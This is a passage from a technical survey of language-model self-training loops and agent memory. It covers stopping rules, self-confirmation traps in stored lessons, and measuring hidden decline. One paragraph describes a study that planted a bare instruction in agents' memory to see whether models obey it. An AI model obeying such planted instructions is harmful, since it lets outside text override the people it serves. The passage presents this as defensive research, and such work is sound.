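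*SWE-growth* (2026) describes another loop, in which a fixed teacher model helps train a software-repair agent. Larger task pools supported more rounds, but going from 101 tasks to 1,000 raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, only from 32.0% to 33.3%. Its score on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

A pool can also run out of useful problems while many others remain. Filtering for correct solutions yields mostly solutions to easy problems, which may be why performance with STaR and ReST-EM declined within five rounds in *Better, Faster*. The paper's own method, which collects more solutions to hard problems, kept improving the model, though by less each round.

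Training can also lose variety when a model writes its own problems. When Li and colleagues removed MM-Zero's reward for varying the types of picture, the proposer increasingly chose a few types that are easy to draw, such as histograms. The 8B model's average score rose from 50.3% to 51.7% in the first round, then fell to 49.4% by the third.

### Plateaus that new problems won't fix

Wrong labels can hold back a loop that has an endless supply of problems, as they probably did in R-Zero and Dr. Zero.

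Software faults can cause a similar decline. Dr. Zero attributes some of its training instability to token IDs, the numbers that stand for pieces of text, being inconsistent from one search step to the next. This inconsistency was more common with the 7B model, the one whose performance declined.

Too much training within each round can be mistaken for too many rounds. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), a speech model labelled recordings for emotion and emphasis, then trained on its own labels. One measure of label accuracy fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 with 50 passes through the data per round, but the labels were much more stable with 10 passes. The data and model differ from those in a language model loop, but Sumit and colleagues found a related problem in a language model, which became overconfident when it trained twice on each answer.

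Even a well-run loop may have a best number of rounds. In the mathematical account given in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026), each round removes some of the noise in the previous model's labels, but also some of the real pattern. Early rounds remove mostly noise, so the error falls. Once little noise is left, further rounds mostly erode the pattern, and the error rises again.

When scores plateau, the model may still be improving in ways the test doesn't detect. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) treats a plateau as a reason to change the measurement first, by looking at results in finer detail, then moving to harder problems, and then to related tasks.

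### Which cause to test first

A developer should start with the checks that need no further training:

1. **Measure the last two versions again on the same held-out problems.** If the difference changes sign between repeats, the test is too small to show whether the loop has stopped. If both versions score near the maximum, harder problems may reveal a difference.
2. **Check about 200 labels from each round against outside answers.** If their accuracy falls from round to round, the filter is the likeliest cause, and another round would train on worse material.
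3. **Compare pass@1 and pass@64 for the current model.** The next round can learn only from problems that the model sometimes solves. If the two figures are close, little remains for the loop to bring out. If the starting model is ahead at 64 attempts, the loop has lost solutions, and the developer could use the starting model to generate some of the next round's training data.
4. **Run a short trial round on new problems and another on the old ones, with the same number of training steps.** If only the new problems help, the old pool was exhausted. If neither helps, a third trial with fewer passes through the data can show whether each round trains for too long.

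Another round is worth running if its expected gain is large enough to measure and to justify the resources it uses. Suppose two versions of a model get different results on 5% of the held-out problems, with one solving the problem and the other failing. With 1,000 problems, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.05/1,000), or about 0.7 points. A gain of 0.5 points, like the one from RemoteZero's last round, would be too small to distinguish from noise. Detecting it at two standard errors would take about 8,000 problems.

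*Sage-Evolve-Preview* offers a rule that is less sensitive to one bad measurement. It divides each gain by the amount of data added, smooths the results, and declares a plateau only when several in a row fall below a threshold chosen by the developer. The problems used for this decision should be separate from those used to report the final score, as they were in *SWE-growth*. Otherwise, the chosen round's score will partly reflect luck. Fitting a curve to the early rounds can suggest where a loop will level off, but the fit may track confidence instead of accuracy. Stopping signals that need no labels are even weaker.

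An alternative to running another round is to draw more answers from the current model. Training uses compute once, while extra samples use it on every question, so training makes more sense for a model that will answer many questions with few attempts each. Extra samples help only if there is a way to pick out the right one. In Strozzi's experiment, choosing among eight programs that fitted the visible examples solved 34.1% of the easy tasks on average. A second copy of the model, trained to predict which programs would work on new examples, raised this by 9.1 points without another round of training for the program writer.

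For essays and advice, pass@K means little without a definition of success. A developer can instead ask people to compare answers from the last two versions without knowing which is which. If they prefer the newer version in 55 of 100 comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the developer should keep the older version or collect more comparisons before running another round.

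## Letting an agent learn from its own notes and skills

An agent that keeps notes can change its behaviour without any training, because the software around the model adds its saved lessons and procedures to the prompt before a similar task. A bad lesson can therefore do more harm than a bad revision to a single answer, because the lesson can cause errors in every later task that retrieves it.

Two systems from 2023 established the approach. In Reflexion, an agent explains each failed attempt in a few sentences and reads the explanation before trying again. This method reached 91% on HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflections. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores programs it has written as skills and reuses them later. Programming suits both ideas because a failed test shows which input the program failed on. On many other tasks, the agent learns only that it failed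 and must work out why.

### How a wrong lesson gets confirmed

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, give the example of an airline agent whose rules forbid paying for a booking change with a travel certificate. Extended over two customers, the example goes like this:

1. **Writing.** The agent tries to charge a certificate, and the payment system rejects it. The agent wrongly blames the order of its steps and notes that it should confirm the new flight before charging the certificate.
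2. **Retrieval.** A second customer asks for a similar change, so the software adds the note to the prompt.
3. **Action.** The agent confirms the flight first, charges the certificate and gets another rejection.
4. **A new note.** The agent has now followed the recommended order and still failed, so it adds a step, such as checking the customer's details first.

The store now holds two notes that treat certificates as a valid way to pay. They look like independent evidence, but the agent wrote the second only because it followed the first. Zhu and colleagues call it a self-confirmation trap when an agent stores such an error as advice. The term would not cover an accurate record of the failed payment.

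*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) looked for this pattern in published logs of Reflexion agents. The agents, based on GPT-3.5-turbo, had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. One task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. The simulator restated the task before every attempt, yet all 14 of the agent's notes were about a tomato and a microwave. The paper calls this memory confabulation, in which an agent stores a false belief about the task and keeps acting on it despite contrary evidence.

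The agent needed notes on 50 of the 134 tasks. On 16 of those, at least half of the notes after the first were near-copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 notes on these 16 named the object the task was about.

To test whether the notes hurt the agent's performance, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and wiped the notes before every attempt. The agent solved two of the tasks on its first attempt, though they had taken seven and eight attempts with notes. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the notes had misled the agent on the first two tasks and that the other 14 were beyond its ability.

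However, the researchers count none of the 16 original runs as solved, but also list how many attempts each took to solve, from 2 to 14. If those attempt counts are right, then within ten attempts the agent with notes solved ten tasks that it could not solve without them, even though its notes named the wrong objects. One possible explanation is that the old logs don't match the file names from which the researchers took the target objects. Such a mismatch would undermine the mug example and the count of 0 out of 121.

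The evidence that agents repeat their diagnoses is stronger. On one programming problem, the agent wrote the same vague explanation nine times without identifying the input that caused the failure. On the 16 household tasks, GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its notes, but on average about half the notes were near-copies, and it solved only two tasks.

Dixit and colleagues then replaced part of the self-diagnosis with a program. It searched the log for actions that had no effect or that the agent had repeated, and added them to the prompt for the next note. The share of notes that named the right object rose to 86%, and the average share of near-copies fell from 64% to 10%. The new prompt also restated the task, which alone could explain why more notes named the right object. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no notes, so better notes did little for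 an agent that lacked the ability to solve them.

### Lessons from luck

An agent can also draw a bad lesson from an accurate record. Suppose a tool has succeeded in 264 of its last 300 runs, or 88.0%. One more failure lowers the rate to 87.7%, which is no reason to switch to a tool that works 60% of the time. But the chance of at least one failure in the next 20 runs is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%, so an agent that writes a lesson after every failure will very likely have a chance to write a misleading one. If that lesson leads the agent to stop using the better tool, it also stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake.

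*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how often this happens, with the design and planned analysis published before the data were collected. The experiment used 256 invented situations, each with a recurring job and two tools, one with a recorded success rate of 80% to 93% and the other with 50% to 70%. A script supplied the previous run, so the researcher controlled both the choice of tool and the outcome. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run and one stored note, and chose a tool for the next run.

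After the better tool failed by chance, the 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when their note was the lesson from that failure. They chose it 0.4% of the time when the note was irrelevant or was a lesson written from a success. Every model had the same record, so the lesson added no evidence.

The instructions for writing lessons came from ReasoningBank, a memory system that uses one instruction after successes and another after failures. The failure instruction calls for recovery procedures, which implies that something needs fixing. Nakayashiki tried two alternatives. One kept the original instructions and added a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. The other used a single instruction for both outcomes and allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change. The table gives the share of runs in which models chose the worse tool after the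 better one failed by chance.

| | Original instruction | With reminder | Single instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in this part of the experiment. One of Opus 5.5's lessons described a single failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". The reminder and the single instruction both reduced the average harm, but neither worked for every model, and both had little effect on Mistral Large 4.

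Only part of the 11.6% consists of clear errors. Half of the records included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points with that statement and about 18 without it. Without the statement, a model could reasonably suspect that the better tool had broken.

Lessons from lucky successes did no measurable harm. When the worse tool had worked by chance, models chose it 0.4% of the time with the resulting lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki also planted a bare instruction to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never obeyed it, but they followed the lessons from chance failures in 12.5% and 10.5% of runs, respectively. Testing whether models obey planted instructions may therefore not reveal this weakness.

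### Errors that survive deletion

Deleting a bad lesson doesn't undo its effects, because records of what the agent did while following it stay in memory. When the agent later writes new lessons from those records, it can arrive at the same mistake again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. In the airline example, a developer could delete both notes and still leave a record of two attempts to pay by certificate in the agent's memory.

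Wang and colleagues compared ways of handling this with three open models on three benchmarks: ALFWorld, WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (simulated school science). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. One design kept only the records of past attempts and their outcomes. For each new task it could write temporary guidance from them, which it then discarded. The averages over the nine combinations of model and benchmark were:

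| What the agent kept | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Lessons and records | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

A more direct comparison changed only whether the agent stored the guidance after using it. Storing it lowered success in all four combinations tested. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, success was 54.7% when the agent discarded its guidance and 26.7% when the agent stored it. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, success was 96.0% without storage and 92.7% with it.

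These results show that stored lessons can lower performance, but they don't establish that reproduced errors are the cause. Old lessons may simply fit new tasks poorly or take up space in the prompt. For more direct evidence, Wang and colleagues traced which lessons had been in the prompt when the agent produced each record. They flagged a lesson if tasks that retrieved it succeeded less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six cases they examined, lessons derived from records produced with a flagged lesson in the prompt were flagged more often. But hard tasks would produce the same pattern, because they tend to retrieve lessons from other hard tasks and fail more often whatever the lessons contain.

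In another test, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for 30 tasks that involved operating apps, with a correct rule in one skill and an incorrect rule in the other. The success rate was 23% with no skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. The drop with incorrect skills amounts to about one task in 30, so this test shows the benefit of good skills more clearly than the harm of bad ones.

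### Separating the roles

One remedy for the self-confirmation trap is to have other models help explain an agent's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues use three models. Two each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work. The third compares the four records with the task rules and the tools' responses, then proposes lessons. The first two vote separately on each lesson, and the system stores only those that both approve. None of the models sees a reference answer.

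In the airline example, this gives several chances to catch the error. Another attempt might have used a credit card and succeeded, which would make the order of the steps a less plausible explanation for the failure. The third model is also not explaining its own failed payment.

Human annotators checked stored lessons from customer service tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark where agents must follow a company's policies. The annotators didn't know which method had produced each lesson. When one agent attempted a task once and stored its own reflections, 22% of them were traps. The share fell to 11% with a version of ReasoningBank that compares four attempts by one model, and to 5% with separate roles.

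The vote can be judged like any other filter, by its true-positive rate, false-positive rate and purity. Of the lessons proposed, 80% were correct.

| Rule | Correct lessons accepted | Wrong lessons accepted | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| First reviewer approves | 90% | 40% | 90.0% |
| Second reviewer approves | 88% | 32% | 91.7% |
| Both approve | 82% | 12% | 96.5% |

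If the reviewers' mistakes were independent, both would accept 0.40 × 0.32, or 12.8%, of the wrong lessons. Both accepted 12%, so they showed little tendency to make the same mistakes here. Zhou's panel of judges, by contrast, often accepted the same wrong mathematics answers. The reviewers had more information, including four records and the tools' responses, but the comparison covers one domain and an unreported number of lessons.

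Most of the improvement in task success came before the vote. On customer service tasks the system had already seen, success was:

- 82.2% with no memory
- 82.9% with self-written reflections from one attempt
- 87.1% with two models making the attempts and a third writing the lessons
- 88.6% when the vote was added

Using a single model in all three roles gave 86.6% to 87.1%, depending on the model. The full method used 85% more tokens than simple reflection to build the memory. On airline, retail and telecom tasks that hadn't contributed to the memory, it averaged 85.1%, compared with 76.4% for no memory. Simple reflection averaged 76.5%, so its unchecked notes barely helped on new tasks.

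Zhu and colleagues also tested how a stored trap affects an agent. They picked cases in which an agent retrieved a known bad lesson, and ran 60 attempts with the lesson unchanged, 60 with it removed and 60 with it corrected. The agent repeated the error in 50%, 30% and 20% of attempts, respectively, and succeeded in 40%, 55% and 65%. If the attempts were independent, the gain in success from removing the lesson is about 1.7 standard errors and could be chance, while the gain from correcting it is about 2.8.

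Review can't catch an error all the models share, and the reviewers here only read old records without trying out the advice on a task. The experiments also froze the memory before testing, so they don't show whether the method keeps working in an agent that adds lessons for months.

### Self-written and curated skills

A skill is longer than a lesson and usually sets out a whole procedure. It is commonly a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts or reference material. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether skills help on 87 professional tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, using fixed tests to score the results. People wrote or selected the curated skills, drawing on existing expertise, and the skills couldn't contain answers to the tasks.

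Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three combinations, the agent also wrote its own skills.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

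Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated ones raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. An obvious reason is that curated skills bring in outside knowledge, while a model's own skills can only contain what it already knows or can find in the task files.

The test procedure probably made the loss larger. One session wrote the skills but was told not to solve the task, and a new session then tried to solve it with those skills but without the first session's reasoning. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to three problems, only the last of which concerns the quality of the advice: the second session sometimes never found the skills, writing them sometimes took the place of work on the task, and some skills contained confident mistakes.

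If the agent instead writes a skill and solves the task in one session, it still has its own reasoning in the prompt and will always find the skill, so the skill should help or hurt less. Li and colleagues originally built the benchmark on a task format that allowed only one continuous session, and they designed a new format to separate writing the skill from solving the task. Separate sessions are the better test for a developer who wants to reuse skills, because a later agent will have only the saved text.

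The SkillsBench result doesn't apply directly to a skill like Voyager's, which an agent saves after it has worked. The agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills before anyone had solved the task, so no success or failure had shaped them.

The gain from curated skills is also an optimistic estimate, because reviewers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The skills they chose were also better than usual, scoring 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with an average of 6.2 for public skills. Curated skills still lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually because they prescribed a procedure that was too elaborate or replaced a better one. Short skills raised pass rates by 19.0 points and standard-length skills by 21.5, but comprehensive skills raised them by only 0.7.

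Checking skills before storing them can recover some of the loss. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new skill before an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-Next could store it, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they gave the approved skills to the agent that writes temporary guidance, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. A skill can pass a reasonable check and still be worse than advice written for the task at hand. If a skill is a program, running it on tests is a stronger check, as long as the tests come from outside the model, because tests the model writes can repeat its misreading of the task.

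### Where stored lessons helped

Storing lessons can still help an agent that would otherwise have no memory. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an agent that stored lessons without a strict check beat the agent with no memory in all nine combinations, by 8.4 points on average. The effect depended heavily on the model. ExpeL, which collects general rules from past attempts, raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate on ALFWorld from 70.4% to 88.0% but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%.

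Lessons can also help when an agent trains on them. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026), an agent that fails a task turns its reflection into at most 24 short training examples. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on these examples in about a minute and a half, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Before a similar task, the software loads the matching adapter.

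On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions with known answers, success rose from 38.8% on the first attempt to 55.8% with the adapters. Part of this gain came from retrying after a failure, since three attempts with no lessons reached 49.7%. The adapters added about six points to that. Putting the reflections in the prompt instead scored 10.3 points lower than the adapters, which is worse than retrying alone.

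Adapters from GAIA's easier tasks also raised success on harder, unseen ones by 10.5 points. However, loading an adapter from an unrelated task made the agent perform worse than it did without one. The agent supplies the explanation, but it trains only after an outside signal verifies that it failed.

### Rules for the store

A developer can let the agent save records freely but restrict what it may turn into advice. A record contains the task, the actions, the tools' responses and the outcome, and it stays accurate even if the agent misunderstood what happened. Full records are long, so the software has to select a few for each task. Kansal and colleagues found that their agent's failed GAIA attempts would have filled its context window more than ten times. Each piece of advice the agent writes should cover one procedure and state when it applies. The instructions for writing advice should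 always let the agent conclude that nothing needs to change.

Each lesson should cite the part of the record that supports it, so that a reviewer can check the claim without trusting the agent's account. For the airline agent, that would be the rejection message and the rule on certificates. A lesson that attributed the rejection to the order of the steps could cite the message, but no supporting rule and no run in which a different order worked. Where outcomes vary by chance, the lesson should also give the number of runs that support it. Essays and advice often have no clear outcome to cite. A customer's reply or a person's correction can serve as evidence, but the agent's own opinion that a letter went well can't. If there is no other evidence, the letter should stay a record and not become a lesson.

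The session that wrote a lesson shouldn't approve it. A second model with access to the records and rules is a reasonable reviewer for notes that only one agent will read, but a person should approve anything that many agents share. The strongest check is to run the same tasks with and without the lesson, as Li and colleagues did with skills, but this takes many runs. If an agent succeeds about half the time, detecting a difference of 15 percentage points at two standard errors takes about 90 runs in each condition. That many runs can be justified for a shared skill, but rarely for a single note.

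An agent that decides which lessons to delete by counting successes can delete useful ones. AutoRefine, as Wang and colleagues implemented it, scores each skill by its success rate multiplied by ln(1 + number of uses), and regularly deletes the lowest fifth of the skills used at least three times. If an agent succeeds on 18 of 20 easy tasks with a worthless skill and on 6 of 20 hard tasks with a valuable one, the worthless skill scores 2.74 and the valuable one 0.91. In their results, AutoRefine beat plain stored lessons in only two of nine combinations, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

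A change in the rules or tools a lesson depends on, or a tool response that contradicts it, is a better reason to delete it. If the correct advice is known, replacing the lesson is probably better than removing it, as in Zhu and colleagues' test. The software should also log which lessons were in the prompt during each task. When a developer withdraws the advice about travel certificates, they can use the log to find the records the agent produced while following it, and the later lessons that drew on those records and need checking again.

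## Checking for hidden decline with few or no labelled problems

A model's average score can hold steady or rise while the model gets worse at problems it used to solve. The most reliable way to find such losses is to check the model's responses against known answers, but developers outside mathematics and programming rarely have many of these. Even 200 labelled problems can be useful for finding losses if the developer chooses them well and has the model answer each one many times. Signals that don't require known answers, such as agreement among samples, are easier to collect, but they can look equally good whether the model is improving or declining.

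### What 200 problems can show

For a model that is right about half the time, the standard error of an accuracy measured on 200 problems is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. A measured 50% is therefore consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 43% to 57%. Testing two versions on the same problems helps a little. If they get different results on 20% of the problems, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2/200), or about 3.2 points, so a decline of less than about six points could be chance.

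Comparing each version only with its predecessor can miss a gradual decline. A model that loses one point per round looks unchanged from one round to the next, but after eight rounds it has lost eight points. A developer should therefore also compare each new version with the starting model and the best version so far.

Part of the noise comes from asking the model to solve each problem only once. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving each of the 200 problems. If it answers each problem once, the difference between two tests of an unchanged model has a standard error of 5 points. With 16 answers per problem, the standard error falls to 1.25 points. The extra answers make the measurement more precise only for those 200 problems, and another 200 might show a different change.

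### Counting problems gained and lost

Even a precise average hides losses that gains elsewhere cancel out. To find these losses, *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tracked results on each problem separately through three rounds of self-training. The study trained Qwen3-8B on 256 new problems per round in three ways. One version kept solutions that matched the known answer, as STaR does, and another kept solutions that matched the majority answer. The third learned from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, as a comparison with outside help. The study also ran the same tests on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B, so any change in that copy's results had to come from the measurement.

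The corruption-to-learning ratio divides the number of problems a model could solve before training but no longer can by the number it has newly learned to solve. A ratio above 1 means that the model can solve fewer of the problems than it could before training.

The ratio of lost to gained problems can mislead if each version answers every problem only once, always choosing the most likely next token. On 200 MATH problems, the untrained copy appeared to lose nine and gain six between two tests, a ratio of 1.5. One problem counted as gained even though the model's success rate on it, measured over 128 attempts, had fallen from 13% to 2%.

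A model that always chooses the most likely token should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but servers process many requests together, and the grouping slightly alters the calculations. Sending requests one at a time reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. When Xu and colleagues did this, the number of changed results fell from 16 in 200 to four.

They instead had the model answer each problem 128 times and first counted a problem as solved if at least half of the answers were right. After that, a solved problem became unsolved only if its success rate fell below 41%, and an unsolved problem became solved only if its rate reached 59%. Under this rule, the untrained copy lost one of the 200 problems and gained none.

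### Losses behind a rising average

The model easily solved most of those 200 problems, so few of them could reveal much. Xu and colleagues therefore had it attempt 10,999 other problems eight times each and selected 1,163 that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. When they measured these again with 128 attempts each, 711 counted as solved. The table shows the gains and losses of the two self-trained versions relative to the starting model.

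| After round | STaR accuracy | Gained | Lost | Majority-vote accuracy | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.0% | 0 | 0 | 55.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 59.0% | 83 | 48 | 58.6% | 57 | 33 |
| 2 | 59.1% | 123 | 98 | 60.5% | 119 | 59 |
| 3 | 60.6% | 149 | 106 | 59.0% | 145 | 88 |

STaR raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model could no longer solve 106 (15%) of the 711 problems it had solved before. In the second round, the number of lost problems doubled while accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, so someone tracking only the average would have seen almost no change.

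Chance explains few of STaR's 106 losses. An untrained model tested the same number of times lost a median of eight problems. Across 20 comparisons between tests of the untrained model, no problem's success rate moved by more than 23.4 points, and 58 of STaR's losses were larger than that. Wrong labels probably don't explain the losses either, because STaR trained only on solutions with the right final answer. A model can still lose other skills when external verification keeps errors out of its training data.

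The 15% figure applies only to problems near the edge of the model's ability. On the 200 ordinary MATH problems, STaR lost only one, as did the untrained copy. The selected problems also came from a well-known training set that Qwen3-8B had probably seen, so some of the losses may have come from training disturbing memorised answers.

The majority-vote results varied widely between runs. On the same 175 problems, three runs had ratios of 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33, while STaR's ranged from 0.45 to 0.74. A developer who trained only once could have concluded either that voting did less damage than STaR or that it did far more.

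### Choosing the labelled problems

A test can detect losses only on problems the model can already solve, so a very hard test can make a harmful training loop look safe. Xu and colleagues predicted before the experiment that majority voting would do the most damage where its labels were least reliable. When they trained on 60 AIME questions, only 26% to 30% of the labels were correct, but the model could still solve every problem it had solved before. It had solved only eight at the start, so there were few it could lose.

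Problems the model solves about half the time are much more informative. On the 175 problems from the seed comparison, STaR's first run lost 19 and gained 27. Only about 15% of the 10,999 candidates had success rates between 25% and 75%, so a developer would need about 1,400 labelled problems to select 200 in that range. The model should then answer the selected problems again, because some will have been selected by luck.

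Fewer than 128 answers per problem can be enough. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the results from 16 of the 128 answers and widened the margins to match, STaR still appeared to lose 64 of the 1,163 problems, compared with seven for the untrained copy. At the same rates, a test on 200 such problems would find about 11 losses for STaR and one for the untrained copy. It would need 3,200 answers per version, compared with about 149,000 in the full experiment.

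### Telling new abilities from luck

The opposite mistake is to credit a self-improvement loop with abilities the model already had. A common test counts a problem as a new ability if the starting model failed every attempt and the trained model succeeded at least once. Suppose training changes nothing, the model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, and each test allows 128 attempts. The model then has a 53% chance of failing every attempt in the first test and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the second, so it would appear to learn the problem about a quarter of the time.

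On AIME, the untrained copy of Qwen3-8B seemed to have learned to solve seven of the 25 problems it had never solved before, with only one correct answer to each. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven. But when Xu and colleagues compared 11 separate tests of the untrained model with each other, 5.8% of its unsolved problems still passed the stricter rule by chance. The majority-vote model's rate was 4.8%.

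They therefore combined the 11 tests into one baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem. For each problem, they used an exact test, corrected for testing many problems, to check whether the trained model succeeded more often than chance would explain. The untrained model never passed this test.

Learning from the larger model detectably improved performance on eight to 11 problems per run among the 22 AIME problems that the starting model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Self-training did so on at most two. Learning from the larger model also raised overall accuracy much more, but Xu and colleagues found that its effect on these rarely solved problems was greater than expected from the overall gain.

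Self-training in this experiment mostly made the model better at problems it could already solve fairly often, as in Strozzi's programming experiment. The evidence is weaker for the ten problems that the starting model never solved. The larger model helped with five of them over its three runs and the self-trained versions with two between them, a difference that could be chance. Three rounds on one model also can't show what a much longer run would do.

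### Answers that never finish

Some apparent losses come from a change in style. The version that learned from the larger model also began writing longer solutions, and the share that reached the token limit before giving an answer rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. By the third round, it appeared to have lost 177 problems and gained 161, the worst ratio of the three. But among the answers that finished, accuracy had risen from 65.6% to 84.5%. This probably overstates the improvement, because finished answers are likely to be for easier problems, but it rules out a simple loss of ability.

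Unfinished answers can also be the first sign of a real collapse. Xu and colleagues ran three more loops that used the majority vote as a reinforcement learning reward, as TTRL does. They trained the model on a separate, easier set of problems and tested it on AIME. All three loops ended with the model repeating itself endlessly. The table shows the third.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
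| AIME accuracy after the round | 18.3% | 29.5% | 9.0% |
| AIME answers cut off by the limit | 4.5% | 47.1% | 95.6% |
| Majority labels that were correct | | 77.9% | 85.1% |
| Answers that agreed with the majority | | 78% | 86% |

The vote gave no consistent indication of when to stop. In one run, the model was already failing to finish almost half of its AIME answers when it produced the labels for the second round, yet those labels were more accurate and more unanimous than before. The easier training problems may have hidden the damage. In another run, label accuracy and agreement fell as the model deteriorated. In the third, the model collapsed after one round, although its first labels were about as accurate as those in the other two.

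Accuracy was misleading too. It rose by 11 points after the first round in the table, which would normally be a reason to continue. In the two runs that lasted more than one round, the share of unfinished answers rose before each collapse. A developer can measure this share without knowing any correct answers. A rise doesn't prove that a model is declining, because the share also rose in the model that was learning to write longer solutions. But a sharp rise is a reason to read the outputs and repeat the test with a higher limit.

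### Why a decline can look like an improvement

Developers often track five other signals that can be measured without known correct answers: agreement among samples, the entropy of the model's outputs, the variety of those outputs, the variance of the reward, and the model's distance from its starting version. All five can change in the same way whether a model is improving or getting worse.

Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and after training gives the first answer 95% of the time. The entropy of its answers falls from 0.97 to 0.29 bits. If matching the first answer earns a reward of 1, the variance of the reward falls from 0.24 to about 0.05. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.33 nats. None of these calculations uses the correct answer, so the figures are the same whether the first answer is right or wrong.

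A collapse may be visible even without labelled problems, as it was when the Self-Rewarded Training model began answering 1 to every question and its reward jumped. A slower decline may show no such signs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, tracked four signals through 15 rounds of self-training with Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH: reward variance, entropy, the share of distinct word sequences in the outputs, and how little the outputs overlapped with one another. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15, but the four signals fluctuated without indicating the decline.

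Wang and colleagues introduce the run with the 15-round decline as R-Zero, but elsewhere they describe it as their own plain loop, which checks answers against the true ones. In their separate run of R-Zero, accuracy peaked in round 9. The decline is therefore better evidence about closed loops in general than about R-Zero. If the plain loop did use true answers, wrong labels can't explain its decline.

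A more likely explanation is that the model's solutions became less varied. The researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems at several points in the run. Between rounds 4 and 15, the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.64 to 1.41, and pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%.

The entropy over solution methods on these held-out problems, which a developer could estimate without known answers, also fell from 1.85 to 1.17. This suggests that measuring the variety of methods on problems outside the loop gives a better signal than counting repeated words. But most of the fall came after accuracy had peaked, and a model that had settled on one good method would show the same change.

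### Measuring whether a new round adds anything

Wang and colleagues propose a different signal, learnable information gain, which compares the text of each round with that of the round before:

1. Take all the problems and solutions from the previous round and train a small language model on them for one pass. The researchers used Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters.
2. Measure how well the small model predicts that same text, using its average negative log-probability per token. Lower values mean better predictions.
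3. Measure how well it predicts the new round's text, and subtract the first figure from the second.

If the small model averages 0.50 on the old text and 0.62 on the new, the gain is 0.12. If the next round's averages are 0.48 and 0.49, the gain is 0.01, so the loop is producing almost the same material again. The researchers stop a loop when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. Here the threshold is 0.012, so a second round below it would end the loop.

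If the small model matched the old text's distribution perfectly, the gain would be

gain = KL(new‖old) + H(new) − H(old)

where H is entropy per token. The gain is zero when the two rounds have the same distribution, and it can be negative when the new text is a narrower selection of the old.

The rule worked fairly well in six existing loops that Wang and colleagues ran for 15 rounds. The gain fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The next table compares the versions each stopping rule would have returned, with the round in brackets. The rule that uses labelled problems stops once held-out accuracy has failed to improve for two rounds, and returns the best version. The average also includes SPIN, another self-play method.

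| Loop | Round 15 | Stop on information gain | Stop on labelled problems | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 28.9% | 43.0% (4) | 43.0% (4) | 43.0% (4) |
| STaR | 36.4% | 44.9% (6) | 45.2% (8) | 45.4% (9) |
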